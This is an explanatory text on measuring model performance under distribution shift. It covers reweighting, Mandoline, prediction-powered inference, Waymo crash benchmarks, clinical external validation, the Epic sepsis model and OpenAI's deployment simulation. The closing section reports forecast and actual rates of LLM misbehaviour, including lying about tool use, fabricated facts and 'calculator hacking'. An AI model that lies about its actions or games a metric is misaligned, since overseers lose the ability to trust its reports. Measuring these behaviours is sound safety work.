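Weighting by accent alone still gives 83%, because it uses the archive's 75% for group B. The 9-point error is almost five times the standard error, so the confidence interval would mislead the company.

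Unlabelled calls from the order line can't reveal this error, because nobody knows whether a transcript is right until a person writes the correct one. The calls do show how common each accent is, and someone listening to them might notice the static. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, point out that without further assumptions the data do not determine a model's performance on the target. If every archive call came over a clear line, the company's data would look the same whether the system got 40% or 75% of noisy B calls right.

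The company can do better if the archive contains a few noisy calls. Suppose 10 of the 200 B calls are noisy, compared with half of B calls on the order line. The system transcribes 4 of those 10 correctly and 146 of the other 190. Weighting by both accent and noise gives an estimate of 73%, close to the true accuracy. But each noisy B call has a weight of 30, so getting one more of them right would raise the estimate by 3 points. The effective sample size is only about 100, and the standard error is nearly 5 points.

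The company can avoid this guesswork by labeling calls from the order line itself. With reference transcripts for 200 randomly chosen calls, it would measure an accuracy of about 74%, give or take 6 points, which is enough to reject 83%. If it could label only 100 calls, it could choose them all from group B, whose accuracy it doubts most. It would then measure about 60%, give or take 10 points, compared with 75% in the archive.

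A random sample from the line gives a fair estimate of accuracy whatever kind of shift has occurred. The estimate from the reweighted archive is more precise than the one from these 200 labels (a standard error of 1.9 points against 3.1), but that helps only if accuracy within each group has stayed the same. The company should therefore treat the reweighted score as a prediction and use some of its labelling budget to check it.

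### Estimating weights without categories

An evaluator who has no categories can estimate the weights with a two-sample classifier, the same tool that measures how far apart two sets of inputs are. Given 1,000 archive calls and 1,000 calls from the line, the classifier estimates the probability that a call came from the line. The weight is the odds:

w(x) = P(line | x) / P(archive | x)

If the two samples differ in size, the evaluator also multiplies the odds by the number of archive calls divided by the number of line calls. Group B contains 600 of the line's calls and 200 of the archive's, so a classifier that used only accent would give each call in the group a 75% probability of coming from the line. The odds would be 3, the same weight as before.

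Reweighting requires accurate probabilities, so high classification accuracy is not enough. A classifier that assigns a call a 99% probability of having come from the line gives it a weight of 99, while one that assigns 99.9% gives it a weight of 999. Both classify the call the same way, but the second gives it about ten times the weight.

Under label shift, the mix of correct answers changes between testing and deployment. The weights depend on the answers, so the evaluator has to estimate the deployment mix. Kimura and Hino describe a 2018 method that does this using a classifier's known error rates. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of refund requests and 5% of other calls. If it flags 22% of calls in deployment, the true share of refund requests, s, satisfies 0.9s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.22, so s is 20%.

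Some weights have no upper limit. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and target inputs have density −log(x), so the weight grows without limit as x approaches 0. They first estimate a bounded quantity, then cap it and convert it back into a weight.

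Several methods reduce large weights. Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit. Kimura and Hino also describe flattened weights, which raise w to a power between 0 and 1, and relative weights, which divide the target frequency by a blend of the source and target frequencies. The table applies these methods to the 1,000 archive calls, dividing by the sum of the weights each time.

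| Method | Weight for A | Weight for B | Estimated accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 91% | 1,000 |
| Full weights | 0.5 | 3 | 83% | 500 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 85% | 640 |
| Flattened (square root) | 0.71 | 1.73 | 87.4% | 832 |
| Relative (equal blend) | 0.67 | 1.5 | 87.8% | 862 |

Clipping makes the estimate more precise by moving it back towards the accuracy on the archive. With clipping at 2, for example, 85% is the accuracy for a line whose callers are split evenly between the two accents, and the company has no such line. A developer may accept this bias in training if it produces a better model. An evaluator who clips should also report the unclipped estimate and the share of weights that reached the limit.

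### Mandoline and user-defined slices

A classifier that sees the whole input may tell the two sets apart by something irrelevant to accuracy, such as a recorded announcement on the archive calls, and the resulting weights are then useless. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by having the evaluator name the differences that matter.

The evaluator writes **slicing functions**, which are yes-or-no rules such as "the image is blurry" or "the sentence contains *not*". Mandoline replaces each input with the rules' outputs and estimates weights from those outputs alone, so other features cannot distort the weights. If the evaluator knows how often a rule is wrong, Mandoline can account for its errors.

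In a test with artificial data, the researchers added an irrelevant feature that was present in every target example but rare in the source data. When the feature was rare enough, classifier-based weights gave a less accurate estimate than no weights. Mandoline's relative error was 1%, because no slice was defined using the feature.

On real datasets, Chen and colleagues used target labels only to check the estimates. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

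| Task and change | No weights | Classifier weights | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling faces as male or female, with more blurry images | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Detecting toxic comments, with a different mix of identity groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, with new genres of text | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

Reweighting in the face task is post-stratification with two categories, sharp and blurry images. Blurry images made up 1% of the source data and 30% of the target data, and the model's accuracy was 97.5% on sharp images and 91% on blurry ones. Each blurry image gets a weight of 30, so the effective sample size is about a tenth of the number of images. The researchers created this shift by changing the share of blurry images, which makes it close to an ideal case for the method.

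For toxic comments, simple keyword rules, such as looking for "man" or "men", worked about as well as human annotations of who a comment mentioned. The sentence task was harder because nobody knew exactly how the genres differed. The slices for that task used the tested model's predictions and uncertainty. Mandoline's worst error across eight models was 5.9 points, compared with 15.6 without weights and 17.9 with classifier weights.

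The choice of slices can matter more than the rest of the method. In another test, the target was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words and that models often misclassify. With one slice for shared words, Mandoline's estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding slices for negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding a classifier's output as a further slice reduced it to 0.6. An evaluator without target labels would not have known that the first estimate was so poor. The source data also included 1% of the labelled HANS examples, without which there would have been few suitable examples to weight.

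Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error that has two parts. The first is bias from relevant properties that the slices leave out, and the second is random error, which grows with the largest weight. In the telephone example, the slices cover accent but leave out line noise. Adding a slice for noise removes that bias but raises the largest weight from 3 to 30.

### Doubly robust and prediction-powered estimates

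A **doubly robust** estimate combines weights with a second model that predicts how well the system will do on each input. Let q(x) be the predicted chance that the system gets input x right, and let aᵢ be 1 if it got archive call i right and 0 otherwise. With m unlabelled calls from the line, x′ⱼ, the estimate is

(1/m) Σ q(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)[aᵢ − q(xᵢ)]

The first term is the predicted accuracy on the line, and the second corrects it using the prediction errors in the archive. Suppose the second model predicts 95% for accent A, which is correct, and 80% for accent B, which is 5 points too high. The first term is then 86%. Calls from B are 20% of the archive and have a weight of 3, so the correction is 0.2 × 3 × (−5) = −3 points, and the estimate is 83%. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, the correction would have been zero on average and the estimate would still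 have been 83%.

Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, developed a formula of this kind for training models, and the version above adapts it to testing. In large samples, the result is correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Kato et al. also split the data in half, fit the weights and predictions on each half, and apply them to the other. This reduces the effect of errors in the estimated weights.

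Kato and colleagues still assume covariate shift, so their method provides less protection than its name can suggest. If B speakers' calls are worse in a way that neither the weights nor the predictions account for, both will reflect the archive's 75%, and the estimate will be 83% instead of 74%.

**Prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids that assumption by using labels from the target. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, write a later version of it as

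estimate = Ȳ_L − ω(P̄_L − P̄_T)

Here Ȳ_L is the accuracy that people measure on a random labelled subset. P̄_L is the accuracy from a cheap automatic judge on the same subset, and P̄_T is the judge's accuracy figure for the whole pool. The coefficient ω controls how much the judge affects the result.

Suppose the company has 10,000 calls from the line and people check 200 of them at random. They find that 72% of the transcripts are right, while the judge passes 80% of the same transcripts and 82% of all 10,000. With ω = 1, the estimate is 72% − (80% − 82%) = 74%. The judge's pass rate on the checked calls is 8 points too high, but the subtraction cancels this error. The 2-point difference between the judge's two pass rates suggests that the 200 calls were slightly harder than usual, and the formula corrects for this.

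The gain depends on R², the share of the variation in correctness that the judge explains. With the best choice of ω, the variance falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²)

where π is the labelled share of the pool. If R² is 0.5 and people label 200 of 10,000 calls, the factor is almost 2, so 200 human labels give about the same precision as 390 would without the judge. A useless judge gives a factor of 1.

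### Reweighted scores for language models

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues combine these ideas in LACE, a method that can estimate a deployment-weighted score. Suppose algebra makes up 20% of a mathematics benchmark but 60% of the questions a tutoring service receives. LACE gives each algebra question a weight of 3 and uses the weights whenever it averages the true results or the signals that are easier to collect. These signals include a language model's grades, comparisons with other models' answers, and the tested model's own confidence.

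This method of computing deployment-weighted scores has so far been proposed only in theory. The proof assumes that the evaluator knows the weights exactly, that the weights have an upper limit, and that the model does as well on the service's algebra questions as on the benchmark's. The last assumption fails if students write vaguer questions than benchmark designers do.

The experiments tested LACE on a related task, estimating how accuracy varies with a property such as difficulty or question length. The researchers tested three models on 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks and gave each method 50, 100 or 200 correct labels. Compared with using the labels alone, LACE reduced average squared error by a factor of 5.5, and the next-best method reduced it by a factor of 2.6. One earlier prediction-powered method did worse than ignoring the judge. It applies the judge's raw scores with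 a fixed coefficient of 1, so a poor judge can add more noise than it removes.

The factor of 5.5 applies to estimating results on those 500 questions. For the wider population of questions, the gain can't exceed 1/π, where π is the fraction of the benchmark's questions that are labeled. This limit is 2.5 when the evaluator has labels for 200 of the 500 questions. The limit exists because even perfect signals can't remove the random variation that comes from which 500 questions are in the benchmark.

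In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to predict a model's score on a new programming benchmark from its results on an old one, without running any code for the new one. Their system, BIS, turns each prompt into a list of numbers and models how common such prompts are in each benchmark. It weights each old result by the ratio of the two frequencies, and clips the largest tenth of the weights.

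They tested four CodeLlama models on two collections of about 1,000 problems each and used the results on each collection to predict the score on the other. The average error was 1.1 percentage points for CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution. For the share of programs that pass their tests, the researchers checked only the smallest model, and the errors were about 2 points.

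These errors are less impressive when compared with those of simpler methods. Linear regression had an average error of 1.7 points, and its errors kept the same size but changed sign when the two collections were swapped. For one model, it was 2.2 points too low when predicting the first collection from the second, and 2.2 points too high in reverse. One would expect this pattern from a method that just repeats the average score from the collection it predicts from. The two collections therefore seem to have had similar scores to begin with, which left little for the weights to correct.

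The results also depended on settings that an evaluator would have to choose without knowing the correct result. Other clipping limits produced errors of up to 5.3 points, and with only 100 prompts from each collection, one prediction was off by 17 points. Shi and colleagues suggest using BIS for inexpensive early screening and checking unusual prompts in the ordinary way, which seems sensible. Two benchmarks can also contain similar prompts but test the resulting programs with different strictness. Weights based on prompts cannot correct this conditional shift.

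### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo uses reweighting in its safety figures to estimate how often people would have crashed if they had driven the same miles as its driverless cars. It adjusts the human crash rate to match where its cars drive.

Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles in suburbs and four times per million miles downtown, and do 80% of their driving in suburbs. Their average is 1.6 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown crashes 1.5 times per million miles, only 6% less than the human average. But human drivers with the fleet's mix of driving would crash 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 times per million miles, so the fleet's crash rate is 52% lower than the matched benchmark. Matching would make the comparison less favourable to a fleet that drove only in suburbs.

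Waymo's driverless miles are concentrated in a few cities. Through March 2026, it reported 80.6 million in Phoenix, 67.1 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 51.8 million in Los Angeles, but only 5.4 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with a benchmark that estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a 94% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes compared with about 50 in the benchmark. Because so few crashes occurred, the observed reduction could differ from the true one by chance, and the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82% and 99% even if the benchmark is exactly right.

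The human crash rates come from public records. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) used state mileage data and police-reported crashes to compare human rates with Waymo's for 11 types of crash over 56.7 million Waymo miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The release notes for Waymo's safety data (Waymo, 2025) list a file of miles and benchmark crashes for what the company calls its Dynamic Benchmark.

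People already drive in every area that Waymo serves, so one condition for reweighting is easy to meet. The other condition, that risk within each area is the same for human and Waymo miles, is harder to establish. In 2023, Waymo listed road type, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation as conditions that a fair comparison between automated systems should take into account. Matching by area captures only some of these differences. An older version of Waymo's data page restricted the human benchmark to surface streets, so that benchmark would not suit freeway trips.

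Crash reporting also differs, because people often do not tell the police about minor collisions, whereas Waymo must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator. Comparing all Waymo crashes with only police-reported human crashes would make Waymo look worse. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the comparison over 7.1 million miles that Lin and colleagues discuss corrected for this underreporting and for vehicle and road type. The size of such a correction is also an estimate, and an error in it would shift the benchmark without widening the usual confidence interval.

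Insurance claims offer a partial check because they do not depend on police reports. A study of 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the human benchmark. The average human drives an older car with fewer safety features, but this explains little of the difference, because the reductions were still 86% and 90% in a comparison with only recent vehicles that had modern driver-assistance systems.

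The telephone company could test its reweighted score by labelling 200 calls from its own line. Waymo cannot run an equivalent test, because nobody can observe how often people would have crashed on the trips its cars made. It can only compare benchmarks that use different records and corrections, which would not reveal an error common to all of them.

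## Testing at new sites and over time

The telephone company can sample calls from its own order line, but a claim about places or years without data needs a different kind of test. A hospital buying a model wants to know how well it will work on next year's patients, and the developer wants to sell it to hospitals that didn't help build it. **External validation** tests a finished model on data from sites or periods not used in its development.

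Tests at new sites and in later periods are still uncommon. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) reviews studies of medical models that combine several types of data. Of the more recent studies, an estimated 20.9% tested whether combining data types helped at another site or in another population, and 4.0% tested whether it helped in a later period at the same site.

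### Why a random split overstates performance

Suppose a developer pools X-rays from five hospitals and puts a random fifth of the images in the test set. Every hospital then supplies both training and test images, so the model can score well by learning patterns that hold only at those hospitals.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays. On a random split, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.78. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with a fracture higher than a randomly chosen patient without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When researchers matched the test images with and without fractures on age, sex, pain and other patient characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on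 hospital details, such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52.

Much of the original score therefore seems to have come from clues about who was being X-rayed and how. If a hospital sends urgent cases to one scanner, a model can use that scanner's images as a sign of a fracture. The clue works equally well in the training and test sets of a random split, but it may be useless at a hospital that uses one scanner for everyone.

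### Holding out whole sites and later periods

To test for this, the developer can train on four hospitals, test on the fifth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test site once. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call this internal-external cross-validation. The developer reports the five results separately and then builds the final model from all the data. In each round, the developer has to repeat every step of model building, including the choice of input features. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026) warns that choosing features before splitting the dataset leaks information from the test cases and inflates the score.

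To support a claim about future performance, the developer trains the model on cases before a cutoff date and tests it on later ones. The test period should extend as far past the cutoff as the model will stay in use without an update. A random split would let the model learn from patients treated after those in the test set.

Collins and colleagues think that holding out data from one later period is rarely useful while a model is still in development, because it leaves less data for training. That objection doesn't apply to a buyer with a finished model, who can test it on records from after its training period.

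A model can score lower at a held-out site because the patients there are different, even if it has learned nothing false. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUROC was 0.76 on their development data and 0.64 on outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68. The outside patients were more like one another, which makes it harder for any model to rank them by risk. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) held out several hospitals in turn and found that errors grew as patients became less similar to those in the development data. A model could therefore do better at a hospital where most patients resemble those in the development data than its overall score at the held-out site suggests.

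### Counting sites instead of records

If accuracy varies between sites, the sample size for a claim about new sites is the number of sites. With k sites and n independent records from each, the standard error of average accuracy across sites is

√((τ² + s²/n) / k)

where τ measures variation between sites and s² variation within them, as in partial pooling. More records per site reduce only the second term. The table uses the values from that example, with average accuracy of 85% and τ of 6 points, and treats the tested regions as a random sample of those the telephone company might enter.

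| Test set | Total calls | Standard error if regions are ignored | Standard error for regions in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 regions, 200 calls each | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 5 regions, 20,000 calls each | 100,000 | 0.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 regions, 20 calls each | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many calls from the same five regions barely reduces the error in the estimated average accuracy, while spreading 1,000 calls over 50 regions halves it. Even if the average were known exactly, accuracy in a new region would still be uncertain, because it would typically differ from the average by about 6 points.

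A **prediction interval** gives the range in which a new site's result should fall. Van Calster and colleagues report one for a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested the model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87.

### WILDS

Machine learning researchers had few shared tests of this kind until *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brought together ten datasets from real applications. Each example is labelled with its "domain", such as the hospital, camera, country or user it came from. Some of the datasets test models on domains absent from training, and others test them on the domain where they do worst.

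The Camelyon17-WILDS dataset contains 455,954 small image patches from lymph node slides of patients whose breast cancer might have spread. The patches come from five hospitals, and the task is to classify whether each contains tumour tissue. Half of them do, so guessing would score 50%. Koh and colleagues trained a standard image model on patches from some of the hospitals, chose the model's settings using patches from another, and tested it on patches from a hospital not used for either. Average accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new hospital.

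Some of the 22.9-point gap could be because the new hospital's slides are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat photographs, in which densely packed plants are hard to count even for a model trained in the same region. The fairest comparison takes two models, one of which was also trained on examples from the new site, and tests both on the same data from that site. For wheat, accuracy was 63.3% with such training and 49.6% without it, so unfamiliarity did reduce accuracy. The tumour comparison used different test patches for its two scores, so it cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of harder slides.

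Three training methods designed for such shifts scored between 59.5% and 68.4% at the new hospital, all below the standard method's 70.3%. On nine of the ten datasets, these methods brought little or no improvement. The exception was a toxic-comment detection dataset, where one method raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

These are early results. The best models in Miller, Taori and colleagues' 2021 comparison reached about 95% at a new hospital, but results from a single test hospital may not hold at others.

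WILDS also overestimates how often performance drops at a new site, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial drop. They left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as differences in location when recognising objects from cars. In medicine, a systematic review described in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* found that most deep learning models did worse on outside data, but only about a quarter of studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

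### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters, but according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, these came from only three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

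*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system. They had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC reported by Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 |
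| AUROC at Michigan | 0.63 |
| Hospitalisations with an alert | 6,971 (18% of all) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Alerted hospitalisations in which sepsis occurred | 12% |
| Sepsis cases with an alert but no timely antibiotics | 183 (7%) |

The last row is the best measure of what the model could have added, because these are the patients doctors might have treated sooner. Staff would have had to assess 38 alerted patients for each such patient.

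Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and had not tuned the model to the hospital. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed at least as many cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, which covers all possible thresholds. The complaint about tuning is fairer, since the study tested the model as hospitals received it and not the best version Michigan could have made.

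Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. The Michigan team used public health surveillance criteria and diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise because it relied on billing codes. The hospital, the years and the definition all changed at once, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the new site.

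Another problem was that the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. When Michigan researchers later tested it using only data from before patients received treatment or tests, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

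### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each adjusted it first.

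| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But false alarms remained common, and staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

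The original model's AUROC in this study ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. The 2021 result of 0.63 was therefore a poor predictor of the model's performance at some other hospitals, as Epic's figures had been for Michigan.

Each AUROC in the table has a margin of error of about 0.01, but a prediction interval for a fifth system, calculated from the four results, runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. The interval is rough, because four systems are too few to show how AUROC varies and they weren't chosen at random. But it illustrates how uncertain a fifth system's AUROC remains, even with data from 227,091 encounters. The thresholds vary even more. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

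In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local adjustment on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the adjusted versions. But they calculated that figure by comparing the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis with the highest score during the whole stay of patients who never developed it. They also tested whether the latest scores at each hour predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse faces when an alert appears. On that test, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

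### External or local validation

Medical researchers disagree about how to respond to cases like this. *TRIAGE* calls external validation a "primary safety requirement" for high-stakes uses, preferably at several institutions, with separate results for each. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue instead that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterward.

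They argue that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where the model will be used. Many models also use information about how a hospital operates. They write that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. Futoma, Simons and colleagues had already objected in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that demanding broad generalisation can lead people to overlook models that are useful in one place.

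Under this proposal, a hospital first tests the model on its past records. It then runs the model in **silent mode**, recording the outputs without showing them to staff, and compares them with what happens to patients. The hospital can use the same data to adjust the model, but it then needs later data to test the adjusted version fairly.

Local validation directly tests how well a model works at the buyer's hospital, but it is hard for small hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. If sepsis occurs in 3.3% of stays, as it did near Boston, a hospital with 5,000 stays a year would need between seven and fifteen months to collect that many cases. External results from similar hospitals could help it rule out a poor model before spending a year on validation.

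The two kinds of test therefore suit different decisions. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends local, later-period and silent tests for use at a single institution, and tests at other institutions for broader claims. Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing across many settings as well as a local study before use. That seems the better policy for a product marketed to hundreds of hospitals, because buyers need some reason to begin a local trial.

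### Monitoring after release

A model that passes its local test can still become inaccurate as patients, equipment and treatments change. Van Calster and colleagues describe how this happened to EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the growing error, so hospitals also need to compare predicted and actual death rates.

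**Inputs** are the quickest to monitor because checking them doesn't require correct answers. The sepsis model cannot give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so a hospital should track how many patients lack one. For scans, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points to scanner hardware and imaging settings. The telephone company could use a two-sample classifier each month to compare recent calls with calls from launch. But a change in inputs may be harmless, and a product name may acquire a new meaning without any change in the inputs.

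Outcomes show which predictions were wrong, but they often arrive late. A model that predicts death within 30 days cannot be fully scored for at least 30 days, and a customer may take weeks to notice a wrongly cancelled order. If customers report most wrong cancellations after two weeks, last week's error rate will look low, so the company should allow each week the same waiting time before comparing them. A change in what staff record can also look like a change in the model's performance, which is one reason Lin and colleagues warn against treating monitoring records as a ready-made evaluation.

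**Feedback** occurs when a system's actions change the data used to judge it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 200 of 1,000 patients will become seriously ill without extra treatment. Staff treat all 1,000 and prevent half of the cases. The records now show 100 cases, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk twofold. A new version trained on those records would predict half the risk for similar patients. If staff then stopped giving them the extra treatment, 200 in every 1,000 would become seriously ill.

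Feedback can also make a model look better. Many studies identify sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may count as a sepsis case because of the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced. The Boston test avoided the problem because the model ran in silent mode. A hospital may be unable to return to silent mode once staff depend on a model. It should therefore keep the results of the silent test as a baseline and record which alerts staff acted on.

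An evaluator should decide in advance what will trigger a new test. Some triggers are events, such as a new scanner, a different treatment policy, an updated model or a new group of users. Others are statistical. For example, if the telephone company's system is 83% accurate at launch, people could check 200 random calls each month to see whether its accuracy has fallen.

| Retest if monthly accuracy falls below | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Chance of detecting a fall to 75% in the first month |
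|---|---|---|
| 77.7% (2 standard errors below 83%) | About 24% | About 80% |
| 75.0% (3 standard errors below 83%) | About 2% | About 50% |

The first limit suits the company if a retest costs little and errors cancel people's orders. When that limit triggers, the company can check a larger random sample, broken down by accent and phone condition, and send cancellations to an agent until it has the results.

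## Replaying real conversations before a model is released

The telephone company can test a new transcription system on last month's calls before switching it on. The old system's transcripts didn't affect what callers said, so the recordings are fair inputs for the new one. Testing a new chatbot on old conversations is harder because users respond to what the chatbot tells them, so only the first message of each conversation is independent of the old model.

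OpenAI takes a real conversation up to some user message and has the new model write only the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this **deployment simulation** in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and use it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

### The five steps

1. **Sample openings.** The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each message with everything before it and discards the rest.
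2. **Generate replies.** The new model writes the next reply to each opening, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Estimate rates.** A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, flags each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
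5. **Check after release.** The same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the results with the forecast.

Because the sample consists of messages, the forecast is a rate per reply and not per user.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The grader tracked 20 categories, including hate, sexual content and false claims about having used a tool.

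The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual release tests include "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these prompts on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

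Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. No model failed on the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of the remaining 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. In the other 14 cases, where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, but it can see which large changes the simulation predicts. In the published figures, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the direction was right in 10 of those 12. That is accurate enough for a safety team to use the predictions to decide what to investigate first.

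The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

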